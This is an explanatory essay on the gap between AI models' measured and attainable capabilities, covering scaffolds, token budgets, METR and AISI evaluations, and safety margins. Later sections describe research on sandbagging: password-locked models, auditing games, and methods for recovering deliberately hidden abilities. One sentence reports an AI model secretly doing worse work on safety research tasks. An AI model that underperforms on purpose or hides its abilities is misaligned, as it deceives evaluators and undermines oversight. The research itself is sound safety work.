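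In that February 2026 comparison, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold of its own. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search files or plan the next steps. Claude Code and Codex both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, with instructions such as keeping a to-do list.

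To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was significant. METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR reran it with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

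Codex and Claude Code normally have a user who checks on the work, but METR's tests had none. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a report offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus several times used most of them on a script that failed to print the answers. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, could improve results moderately. It also thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might be much better at using Codex, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon.

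Even a scaffold that only doubled a model's time horizon would matter to a forecaster, because the gain could be equal to four months of progress. That is how long the time horizons of the best models took to double in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's comparison makes a very large gain unlikely for these two models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one because the measurements are imprecise. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that a strong model's time horizon depends most on the tasks it solves about half the time, and that METR's set had few tasks that long.

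### Five models on GAIA

Starace's June 2026 experiment included the simple loop (ReAct), the scaffold that plans first, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The planner splits up the task, the actor carries out the parts, and the rater reviews the progress and can ask for revisions. All five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next.

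Before collecting the data, Starace preregistered several predictions, including that the three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, would be less sensitive to the scaffold than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Software errors spoiled some runs of the Claude models, so the last column shows the gap on the harder level if those runs count as failures.

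| Model | Level 1, spoiled runs left out | Level 2, spoiled runs left out | Level 2, spoiled runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, because Opus had the largest gap there, with 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. But GPT-5.5, also one of the strongest models, had the smallest gap, so the results do not show that the gap generally grows either.

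The pattern at Level 1 arises partly because the questions are easy. Opus already got 83% of them right in the simple loop, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. Haiku had a large gap at that level because the plan-first scaffold cut its accuracy to 22.6%, more than 20 points below its best. A scaffold that suits a strong model can therefore harm a weak one.

A scaffold that helps one company's models may also do little for another's. Starace found that the three-role scaffold clearly beat the simple loop on the harder questions for all three Claude models after excluding the spoiled runs, but found no clear advantage for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Another preregistered prediction, that planning first would help on document-reading tasks, also failed. Experienced people can evidently misjudge which scaffold will help, so it is harder to tell how much effort a given gain would take.

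Several limits make the 28 points hard to interpret:

- The models' reasoning mode was off. A scaffold that makes a model plan and review its work may partly replace that mode, so the gap could be smaller with it on.
- Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished. Most of the losses came from an error code that Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned and the testing software could not read. It mainly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds. If the lost runs were on harder questions than the rest, leaving them out overstates the gap, and the true figure for Opus may lie between 14 and 28.
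- The simple loop had different tools. It came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. For Opus, Starace's statistical model gives the two structured scaffolds almost the same advantage over the loop, so better tools could account for much of the gap.
- The difference between the best and worst of three scaffolds can never be negative. Chance alone would produce a small gap, so the four to six points for GPT-5.5 may mean very little.

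The difference in tools matters less to a forecaster than to someone designing scaffolds, because providing better tools is also elicitation. Whatever caused the gain, testing Opus only in the simple loop would have badly underestimated what it could do on these questions. Other researchers reported a gap of about the same size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a programming benchmark, between 33% and 62.2%.

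### Price and accuracy

A scaffold can also make the same result cheaper. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, studied 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes the accuracy and cost of each run. For most of its benchmarks, the leaderboard compares a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold cut the price of the same accuracy about a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch could be worth two years of progress.

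To compare scaffolds with models, they first converted accuracy p to the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, improving from 94% to 95% counts for more than improving from 50% to 51%, because the first removes a sixth of the remaining failures and the second only a fiftieth. Gundlach and colleagues could predict about 52% of the variation in these scores from the benchmark and the price of the run. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

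How much of the variation scaffolds and models each explain depends on which ones are in the data, so this result does not mean that scaffolds generally matter more than models. All 18 models came from leading developers, and the choice of model would have explained more if the data had included much weaker ones. Gundlach and colleagues also stress that they measured gains against one general scaffold, in which the model performs every action by writing Python code. Many of the specialised scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that could not use tools at all.

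In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro in three open-source scaffolds. Changing the scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed the success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference in success rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Each scaffold also had typical failures that were the same for both models. For example, runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

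### What could explain the disagreement?

The gain from a new scaffold probably depends partly on how good the testers' starting scaffold is. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it had already developed for long tasks, and found no measurable improvement. Starace started from the standard loop that came with the testing software, and Gundlach and colleagues started from a general scaffold that had to work on every benchmark. Unlike METR, Gundlach and colleagues report exceptionally high performance for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The tasks also differ, so the starting scaffold may not fully explain the difference in results.

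How much a scaffold helps also depends on what a task requires. A model may fail a GAIA question because it cannot find the right web page, and a better search tool fixes that. In METR's programming tasks, a plain scaffold already lets the model run code and read the error messages, which covers much of what it needs. Scaffolds may matter even less when a task doesn't require a long chain of actions. According to Starace, a 2026 study by Gringras made 62,808 measurements on safety benchmarks and found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same.

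METR's 2024 study suggests that the developer's training also matters. Training a model to use tools and correct its mistakes already provides much of what a scaffold once added. But Starace's models had presumably all had such training, and the gaps still ranged from 6 to 28 points on the harder questions. Training for agent work may reduce the gap for one scaffold but leave a large gap for another, especially if the developer trained the model with a particular scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic benefits from improving Claude and Claude Code together, but say their data cannot show it.

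Finally, a limited budget can turn a difference in token use into a difference in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one scaffold needs 100,000 tokens to solve a task and another needs 4 million, a 40-fold difference like the largest in Golev's results. Both solve it with a budget of 8 million tokens, but only the first does with a budget of 1 million. The difference in token use therefore doesn't show up in accuracy under a generous budget like METR's, and under a tight budget it looks like a difference in ability. In the notation used earlier, a scaffold that needs fewer tokens raises A(m, E) when the effort limit E is small and may add nothing when E is large.

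None of these experiments followed the same scaffolds through several generations of models, so they cannot show directly whether the gap is shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues say their data are too thin to show any trend over time. They say future models might build whatever tools they need, which would make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, but they expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now. On any one benchmark, the gap must eventually shrink as scores approach 100%. By then, testers will usually have moved to harder tasks, where a large gap can appear again, as it did for Opus between GAIA's two levels.

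### Does the ranking of models survive a change of scaffold?

If each scaffold raised every model's score by a similar amount, a forecaster could avoid much of the problem by predicting which model will score higher rather than the score itself. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether this would work, although much of their data comes from the same leaderboard.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports that rankings are stable. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks, and had results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one test, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used a particular scaffold, chose a subset of tasks using only the others, and then predicted from this subset how the agents set aside would do on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks,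 the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.92, where 1 means the same order, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. In the same test, the predictions accounted for only 65% of the variation in actual scores.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find that changing the scaffold can change which model looks best. Their main data are 29,923 runs, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They count a model run at two different levels of reasoning effort as two models. Their method splits the variation in results into parts. V(model) is the part due to lasting differences between models. V(model, task) comes from models being better at some tasks than others, V(model, scaffold) from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and V(rest) is whatever remains. The reliability of a ranking based on T tasks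 and K scaffolds is then

R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/T + V(model, scaffold)/K + V(rest)/(T × K)]

A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. Adding tasks shrinks two of the unwanted terms but leaves V(model, scaffold)/K unchanged. Suppose V(model) is 1 and V(model, scaffold) is 0.5. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks the testers add. With three scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.86.

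In the real data, this reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 depending on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.10. They also estimate how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, where 1 is full agreement. The estimate is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain (range 0.004 to 0.577) because the leaderboard ran only two scaffolds on that benchmark.

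The two papers' results are compatible because they concern different changes. Ndzomga tested whether agents' ranking on a few tasks can predict their ranking on all the tasks when each agent keeps its scaffold. That does not show whether the models would rank the same in a different scaffold. Ndzomga's correlation stayed above 0.90 even on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark where Hardy and colleagues found the least agreement between scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also got very reliable results, between 0.935 and 0.994, when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold.

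Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds directly and found evidence that a new one can reorder models. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only about a 58% probability of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same. Their result for CORE-Bench Hard seems to conflict with the high agreement that Hardy and colleagues found there. The best models in the benchmark's own scaffold were not the best in Claude Code, and the correlation was negative. But the Claude Code results were for Claude models. If those models are close in ability, small differences can reverse their order, even though they would beat much weaker models in both scaffolds.

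Rankings are safest when the models are far apart or when the forecast names the scaffold. A forecast that one model is better than a close rival regardless of scaffold can't be settled without results from several scaffolds. Running another thousand tasks in the same scaffold would mostly confirm the order in that scaffold.

### How METR chooses scaffolds and budgets

Forecasters often predict time horizons, so the amount of elicitation behind those measurements matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they are made. For each new model, METR tests the setup on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger, separate set, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards it checks whether the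 token budget was large enough and whether the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Choosing a scaffold for each model makes sense if models respond differently to scaffolds, and METR had some evidence that they do. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. The published time horizon therefore comes from a short search for a good protocol. It is likely to be closer to attainable capability than a score from one fixed scaffold, but two models' time horizons may reflect different scaffolds and different amounts of tuning. According to Starace, engineers in METR's original time horizon study spent two to three weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others.

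By May 2026, some models had become too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A scaffold that runs code and keeps whatever passes cannot help much with such a task, because only a person can tell whether the work is good. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex used the earlier tasks, so it gives little indication of how much a better scaffold would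 help on the newer ones.

Longer tasks also make the token budget more important. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from December 5, 2026, on why the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently improved faster than its earlier trend while two broad measures of their capability have not. As a possible reason, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, though it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, raising the token budget by the same amount for every model would help some much more than others, and could change their ranking even in a single scaffold.

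## Why do tests before release fall short, and can the shortfall be estimated?

Before a release, a single team often has only a few weeks to test a model, with a limited budget and existing tools. After the release, thousands of people can try to get better results from the same model with no deadline, so later results will often be better than the first. On release day, a forecaster has only the first results and must estimate how much better the later ones will be.

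### What limits the testers

METR (2024) designed an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. The protocol is meant to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. METR chose a month because it thought a company could reasonably delay a release that long. If a developer's team can't get much more out of a model in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy improvement, and general progress in building agents may later make a difficult one easy.

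Some low scores come from faults that have little to do with ability. METR (2024) calls these spurious failures in its guidelines on elicitation. A model may refuse a task on ethical grounds, do half of it and suggest that somebody else finish, or wait for a confirmation that never comes. The scaffold may also cut off part of the instructions. A bug fix or a little fine-tuning usually removes such failures, so METR tells testers to repair them or count the run as a success. It tells them to leave real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, in the results if they have tried to fix them on practice tasks and could not. METR based these categories on its own experience and had not confirmed them by experiment.

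Even careful testers miss some of these faults. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This correction is biased upwards, because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failed runs. The correction raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

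Outside testers also depend on what the developer gives them. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not check this independently. The interface METR used could not return several outputs per request, so its scaffold needed more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt to compensate. For technical reasons, METR also could not run OpenAI's own Codex scaffold on exactly the same tasks.

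Testers sometimes limit a model's performance on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on computer security tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the capped results understate what the best models can do but stay comparable over the years. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

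The model can also change after the test. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at another point in its development. The newer checkpoint became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. It counts as a different model if a model is defined by its weights.

A model may also do less than it can. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

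Even a team with none of these problems would be small compared with everyone who will use the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that testers often stand in for people who might misuse a model. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more capable than the few lone terrorists they stand in for, but they cannot represent the whole machine learning research community, whose methods keep improving. A forecast of the best result anyone will get within two years has to account for what that community will achieve.

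### From 24 of 81 to 81 of 85 on InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In a "capture the flag" (CTF) exercise, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Software checks the flag, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of the 81 exercises it tried, or 30%. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that they had solved 81 of 85, or 95%, using well-known techniques. Compared directly, the two results suggest that better elicitation tripled the score in nine months.

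Most of that comparison is invalid, because Palisade did not use Gemini. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the reasoning model o1-preview to make plans. Neither project ran Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's setup, so the results do not tell us how much DeepMind had missed. Palisade's own tests give a better estimate, because they include GPT-4o in both a simple agent and an improved one:

| Agent | Model | Attempts allowed per exercise | Solved, out of 85 |
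|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Simple | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o's score rose from 31% to 93% without any change to its weights. Extra attempts account for part of this, but the improved agent, with half as many attempts, solved 36 more exercises than the simple one. The stronger planning model added only two more exercises.

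The gain was large partly because the simple agent was very limited. It could take only ten actions per exercise, kept only the last five in its history, and received at most 500 characters of each result. Turtayev and colleagues gave the improved agent its full history, longer results, 30 turns and a set of standard hacking tools. They had it write its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through. They also used a feature of GPT-4o that kept its commands and answers in the correct format.

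When the improvements were removed one at a time, each removal reduced the number of exercises solved by two to eight, and removing the formatting feature had the largest effect. A more elaborate agent that tried several approaches at once did no better. The total gain therefore came from several ordinary repairs that partly substituted for one another. A team that had made only half of them would probably have got most of the benefit.

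Memorised answers may have inflated the scores. The agent sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other exercises, so Turtayev and colleagues asked it to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them in exercises that may just have been easy. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models had seen part of the set in training, which could also explain why the GPT models started ahead of Gemini. Memorisation is less likely to explain GPT-4o's improvement, because the model had the same training in every test. However, more attempts and turns gave it more chances to submit a remembered flag.

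A prediction that some AI system would solve 90% of these exercises by the end of 2024 came true because of Palisade's work, but that work does not show whether a prediction about Gemini 1.0 was correct.

### Token budgets in security tests

The exercises in InterCode-CTF are short, and Palisade's agent often solved them in one or two turns. Professional security work takes much longer, so the token budget matters more. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers typically allowed. Until late 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed the results, because models got stuck and could not recover.

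AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after more than 10 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million-token limit would have counted them as failures. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A single attempt at the full token budget cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because reliable results require many tasks and several attempts at each.

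AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, explains why a token cap has such a strong effect on time horizons. For 78 of AISI's own security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it compares how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine how long a time horizon can be.

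For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's usual definition. A forecast that the time horizon would reach ten hours would be right only at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Among models from the past year, time horizons also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget.

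Simulated attacks on whole networks show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Other kinds of task respond differently. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, took the budgets that published tests typically use on five public benchmarks and raised them:

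| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
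| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose only slightly, partly because their typical budgets were already large. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where even 600 times more tokens hardly helped.

These gains depend on generous marking. A model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user with a real question usually has nobody to confirm the answer. Such feedback is more realistic in hacking exercises, because an intruder knows when a break-in has worked. All ten models that AISI tested on its security exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

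A larger testing budget may help less with defending a network than with attacking one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on an attack benchmark success rose with spending, while on a defence benchmark more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. METR likewise saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. Forecasters therefore have to estimate any correction for small budgets from the same kind of task they are forecasting.

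### Safety margins

Under METR's example protocol, testers measure an AI model's capabilities, add a margin for improvements they did not find, and compare the adjusted result with a danger threshold set in advance. Engineers similarly build a bridge stronger than their calculations require when they cannot test it under every possible load.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels. Level n contains tasks that take a person between 4ⁿ and 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, from a few minutes at level 0 to several weeks of work at level 6. Testers average the model's success rates within each level and add up the seven averages. The score in hours is then

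H = 4^(sum of the averages) / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds at rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. These sum to 3.34, which gives an H of 1.7 hours. Suppose the testers think better elicitation could add one full level, a margin invented here for illustration. The sum becomes 4.34 and H rises to 6.8 hours. If the danger threshold is 4 hours, the developer has to take precautions even though the measured H is well below it.

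The right margin depends on the developer's plans, and it is larger if the weights will be published, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. METR does not recommend a general figure and refers to its rough measurements on GPT-4. It offers one very cautious rule, that if H is below one hour, the chance of a catastrophe is unlikely to exceed 0.1%, even after a fourfold increase in training. This rule is little help with today's leading models, which can complete much longer tasks.

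METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the results, and somebody later compares the projected performance with what the model achieved. Regular comparisons would give testers a track record for their margins, like the one forecasters build for their predictions. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way when it published the guidelines.

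A safety margin is pessimistic by design, so it makes a poor forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR combined the uncertainty in the measured time horizon with a range of past growth rates, and took the value that only 2.5% of projections exceeded. The result, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, was about five times the measured 2 hours 42 minutes and far too high to use as a best guess. The projection also covers models that OpenAI might develop by then, so it is not an estimate of the elicitation gap in a single model.

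### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

To choose a margin sensibly, testers need to know how much their methods tend to miss. They normally can't measure this because nobody knows the model's full ability. Researchers get around the problem by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether a given method recovers it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to find, so the share recovered is

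(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability. (These numbers are invented.)

Fine-tuning worked very well when good examples were available. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others. But when the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower however many the researchers used. Rewarding good answers still recovered most of the ability when the researchers had only poor examples, provided they could recognise a good answer and the examples were not too poor. Testers may not be able to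 recognise good answers on tasks at which a model is better than they are.

Prompting was much less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train them, it got two right.

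The same project found that fine-tuning on one correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made the underperforming ones hard to identify. This is not a problem for forecasting, because the elicitation gap includes any improvement, whatever caused the low score. Examples from a different test did not work, so testers may need a correct solution for each kind of task they care about.

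In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in a text. They reused prompts and specially trained test models from Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). They compared how the heads' activity varied together when the prompt asked for correct answers and when it encouraged wrong ones, then switched off the heads whose links had weakened most. In all four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. However, the method needs a run with honest answers for comparison, so it is of little use to testers who have never seen the model do its best.

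These experiments cover only part of the elicitation gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the experiments do not measure how much a model would gain from tools, a scaffold or long further training. Taylor and colleagues note that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model suppresses for its own reasons. A method that works on these test models could therefore still miss a great deal in an ordinary model, though one that fails on them is too weak.

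### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Small models do no better than chance on a task, and scores start to rise only above a certain size or amount of training. Forecasters have no trend to extend while every available model is still at chance level.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear earlier still. They describe a model's score by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text:

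score = a × max(L* − L, 0) + b

Here b is roughly the chance level and L* is the loss at which the ability appears. The score stays at b until L falls below L*, and then rises in a straight line with slope a. The value of L* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

L*(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and c to the results. They then set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a future model should be able to do the task from a prompt alone.

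They checked the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The predicted loss was always within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases they could predict the ability from models trained with a quarter of the computation it required.

Howe's more recent *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when abilities would appear in individual training runs from earlier changes inside the model. Howe recorded every prediction before the data existed. The work covers only small models, and only abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, so it is still far from predicting what the next leading model will do.

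These methods predict what later models will do with a simple prompt, which helps with forecasts about the next release. The fine-tuned score is more useful for predicting how far an existing model's score will rise, because it is a lower bound on the capability attainable under any effort limit that allows such training.

### Extending a curve of score against budget

When results improve steadily with the token budget, testers can run a model at several affordable budgets and extend the curve. If every tenfold increase in the budget adds g points, a score S(B₀) at budget B₀ implies

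S(B) = S(B₀) + g × log₁₀(B / B₀)

McFadyen and colleagues estimate g from the last doubling they can afford:

g = [S(B₀) − S(B₀/2)] / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 37% with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points, and the formula predicts 50% with 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use g only to describe how steep a curve still is at the largest budget they tested. They count a curve as almost flat if g is below 1.

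AISI's security results fit such a line up to 50 million tokens, but there is good reason to expect smaller gains at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with up to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but past a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before. If gains slow in the same way in the example, 50% would be too optimistic.

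A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to ability. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) finds that the curves of agents that decide when to stop reflect both progress and persistence. If an agent gives up after 3 million tokens, a budget of 30 million won't help, but a scaffold that tells it to continue might. Testers should therefore check whether the unsuccessful runs used up their budgets.

*Beyond Success Rate* recommends drawing the whole curve of score against budget from the same set of runs. Testers give the model a large budget and then calculate what it would have scored had they stopped it earlier. METR could do this in its GPT-4 study because the agents did not know their budgets. An agent that knows it has few tokens may choose a quicker strategy, so cutting a long run short could underestimate its score on a small budget.

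A single run is not enough to predict how much further an agent will improve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could predict the later progress of research agents from the first 5–20% of a run. None did better than assuming the score would not improve further. Scores rose in steps separated by long flat stretches, and the models predicted gains that never came. With several runs of each task, the models could at least tell which tasks had more room for improvement.

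AISI still lists predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute runs as an open question. Even a perfect prediction would cover only longer runs in the same setup, because a better scaffold or a new tool can raise performance at every level of compute.

### Applying past gains to a new model

Another approach is to assume that a new model will improve after release as much as earlier models did. The table below uses invented scores for three past models. It applies each model's gain in two ways to a new model that scores 70% on release day.

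| Past model | At release | A year later | Ratio | New model, if the ratio repeats | New model, if the change in odds repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 77% | 74% |
| B | 40% | 52% | 1.3 | 91% | 79% |
| C | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 105% | 82% |

Model C's ratio gives an impossible score. Using the odds of success, p / (1 − p), avoids this. Model B's odds rose from 0.67 to 1.08, a factor of 1.625. The new model's odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and multiplying them by 1.625 gives 3.79, or a score of 79%. With model B's history, the two methods give estimates 12 points apart, enough to decide many forecasts.

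The choice of starting score matters just as much. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o's final result was three times its score with one attempt, but only 1.8 times its score with ten. Neither ratio should be applied to a new model whose testers already used a good agent and several attempts. Past gains are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to publish a later result if it beats the first one.

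Gains may also change from one model generation to the next. Developers now build in some techniques that outsiders once had to add, which should make the ratio smaller. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably, so the ratio could grow if release-day budgets stay the same.

Joel Becker and Eli Lifland tried to forecast these gains more systematically, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. They started from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected, then estimated how such gains grow over time. Their results were very rough, and they mainly concluded that the existing data are insufficient.

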